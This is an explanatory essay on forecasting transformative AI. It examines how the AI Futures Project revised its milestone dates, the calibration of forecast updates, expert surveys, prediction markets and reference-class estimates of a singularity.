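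Todd suggests adjusting the timelines that company leaders give, because things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, something they expected within a year would take one to three years, and most of that range lies after 2027. But Todd's rule comes from short forecasts, and FrontierMath shows how much errors can grow over longer periods.

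### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027, the year the group thought most likely. The group's median forecast was later. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance passes 50%.

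The group's later updates gave medians for different milestones.

| Update | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 as the most likely year |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 |
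| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Probably 2027, according to all authors |

An Automated Coder replaces a company's programmers, while a SAR replaces all its researchers and will probably be harder to build. The table therefore understates how far Lifland moved in November. In August he did not expect even an Automated Coder until January 2030. Kokotajlo changed his mind less, because he had already given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

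The dates alone also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. Lifland and colleagues reported that in August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. Both therefore already considered 2027 possible before the large shift in probability towards it in November.

Good forecasts can change often, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change. If forecasters can already tell that next month's evidence will probably make them more confident, they should be more confident today. Forecasters who overreact to the latest news tend to swing one way and then back, while those who underreact keep moving in the same direction.

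The size of the swings can also show whether a forecaster is overreacting. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts with a probability p, the squares of all later changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average by the time the answer is known. For a starting probability of 50%, that is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50%, to 20% and to 50% again has already reached 0.36 (4 × 0.3²) before learning the answer. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who often did this would be overreacting.

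In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates. It then moved them earlier three times in a row. This looks more like caution than overreaction, since the group moved further in the same direction with each new batch of evidence. But three changes are too few to be sure, particularly since the last one concerns a different milestone.

In April the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier, citing METR's new task set, results for three new models and an updated estimate of how quickly time horizons were doubling. These are reasonable grounds for an earlier date, although METR's change of tasks accounted for some of the apparent speed-up. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, this cut alone brings the milestone forward by about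 six months (log₂ 3 = 1.6 doublings). If forecasters lower the requirement whenever a new model impresses them, progress towards it can look faster than it is.

In November the group relied heavily on one METR report, though the group's own model had assigned a very low probability to an acceleration that large. Suppose AI really is speeding up progress that much in 4 of 100 cases, and METR detects it every time but also reports it by mistake in one in ten of the other 96. METR would report about 14 accelerations, of which 4, or 29%, would be real. Someone who fully trusted the model should therefore have remained doubtful after reading METR's report.

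The group had good reason not to trust its model that much, because events had already forced it to bring its dates forward twice that year. The group was probably right to make a large change in November. Whether the change should have been so large depends on how reliable METR's estimate is, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would help outsiders judge that.

Agreement among forecasters adds less support than it appears to, because people who know each other and change their forecasts after reading the same report don't independently confirm it. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world in which, for example, Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra said in November that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more and better evidence.

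### What researchers expect

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told participants to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

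The answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Half the participants were given probabilities and asked for the year by which each would be reached, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The others were given years and asked for probabilities, and their 50% date was 34 years away. Because the groups were chosen at random, this gap suggests that many researchers had no firm date in mind. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates also depend on how analysts turn each person's three answers into a full curve and then combine the curves.

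*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked participants about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Other participants estimated how soon machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow machines that could do every task. Their median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty.

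Researchers have moved their dates both later and earlier. When some participants in a 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined 50% date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). By December 2024, the 50% date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans had fallen to 2042. AI Impacts, the organisation behind these surveys, did not publish that result until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis included 1,580 researchers, only 10% of those invited replied, and employees of leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers are two years old and come from the same survey that put a solution to a Millennium problem in 2054, so they are a poor guide to 2027.

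In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half thought recursive self-improvement already existed or would arrive within two years. But the survey's definition required only that a system help create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human intervention. More than half thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The survey came before METR's report, and 103 people may not represent the whole field.

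Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives his own probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which are more cautious than the group's November forecast but are for a different milestone. He also gives a 25% chance that it would take under three years to go from AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI actually doing half of them, and a 50% chance that it would take under ten.

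| Who answered | What they had to forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | The same | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Cybernews survey, October 2026 | AI at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones | 22% say it exists, 24% expect it within two years |
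| Cybernews survey, October 2026 | AI that helps build a better version of itself, which can continue with little human involvement | 26% say it exists, 21% expect it within two years |
| Cybernews survey, October 2026 | AI considerably better than the best experts in a wide range of intellectual fields | 6% say it exists, 21% expect it in six to ten years |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |
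| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Share of American working hours in which generative AI helps, in 2030 | 18% (experts), 10% (public) |

The percentages in the Cybernews rows are shares of respondents, while those in the AI Impacts and Alexander rows are probabilities. If 22% of researchers say AGI exists, that does not mean there is a 22% chance that it does, because researchers may agree about what AI can do and disagree about what counts as a well-trained person.

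### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a set amount, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 20 cents suggests a probability of roughly 20%. Traders who are wrong lose money, so they have a reason to be careful that survey participants lack. But the price is only as meaningful as the rules for when the contract pays. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that markets cover only a small range of questions and that people exploit their wording.

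The wording of a forecasting question matters a great deal. The best-known question about AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people compete for accuracy rather than trade contracts, requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a long conversational test and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. An AI company could automate all its research, and the question would still be open if no robot had built the car.

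Traders' financial incentives also distort market prices for unlikely or revolutionary events. Suppose the true chance of superintelligence in the next year is 1%, and a contract that pays $1 if it arrives costs 3 cents. Betting against it means tying up 97 cents to earn 3, which is less than a savings account might pay, so traders may leave the price too high. The price can also be too low if traders expect superintelligence to cause so much upheaval that their winnings would be worthless. Market prices are therefore most useful for near-term events with clear rules, such as benchmark scores or model releases.

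### What a record can show about something new

A singularity would be the first of its kind, so there is no past success rate to consult. Every singularity forecast whose date has passed has been wrong, but that would also be true a year before a real singularity. These failures are a reason to distrust confident forecasts like Simon's, but they provide little evidence about when a singularity might happen.

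The past record is little help in estimating the chance of a singularity within a year, because the estimate depends heavily on whether the record is measured in time or in research effort. Under one simple rule, an event that has not occurred during a stretch of length T has a chance of E/(T + E) of occurring in the next stretch of length E. AI research has gone on for 70 years since the Dartmouth conference, so the chance for the next year would be 1/71, or 1.4%. If we instead measure effort, and effort triples each year, all effort so far, including this year's, adds up to 1.5 times this year's, and next year's is 3 times this year's. The chance would then be 3/4.5, or 67%.

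Neither figure is a sensible forecast. Counting years gives 1970 the same weight as 2026, although far fewer people worked on AI in 1970 and computers were far weaker. Counting effort would have given a 67% chance of a singularity in every year that effort tripled, which implies only a 0.4% chance of seeing none in five such years. Because the two methods give such different results, a forecast has to depend almost entirely on evidence about current AI, such as how much it speeds up research.

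Accurate benchmark forecasts only partly help in judging whether a singularity is near. People who expect runaway progress and people who expect steady exponential growth both predicted rising scores, so rising scores are little help in deciding between the two views. Suppose someone gives runaway progress a 25% chance and steady growth 75%. If this year's benchmark results had a 60% chance of occurring under runaway progress and a 50% chance under steady growth, they should raise that 25% only to about 29%. The results are much stronger evidence against the view that AI would stall.

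According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that they did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens first. People who can forecast next year's benchmark scores may likewise do worse at forecasting what automated researchers would do, especially since nobody has been able to practise on that question.

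In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania also distinguishes predicting that AI will improve quickly from predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right, but asks where the growth and job losses are if the second is right too. Their absence counts against a rapid transformation of the economy, but hardly against an intelligence explosion inside an AI company.

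*AI 2027* has predicted the pace of AI well so far. In April 2026 its authors thought events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by August they had raised this to 70% to 90%. But most of the predictions they could check were about the period before AI takes over research. Their forecasts about the feedback loop are a more relevant test, and these did badly, since they had not expected the speed-up they now believe is happening. They underestimated the acceleration, which favours an earlier date, but the error also shows that they did not understand the process well enough to predict its strength three months ahead.

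The November forecast may be hard to score even after 2027, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. If companies do slow down and no SAR appears, the forecast will not have failed, and people will have to argue about what would have happened without the slowdown.
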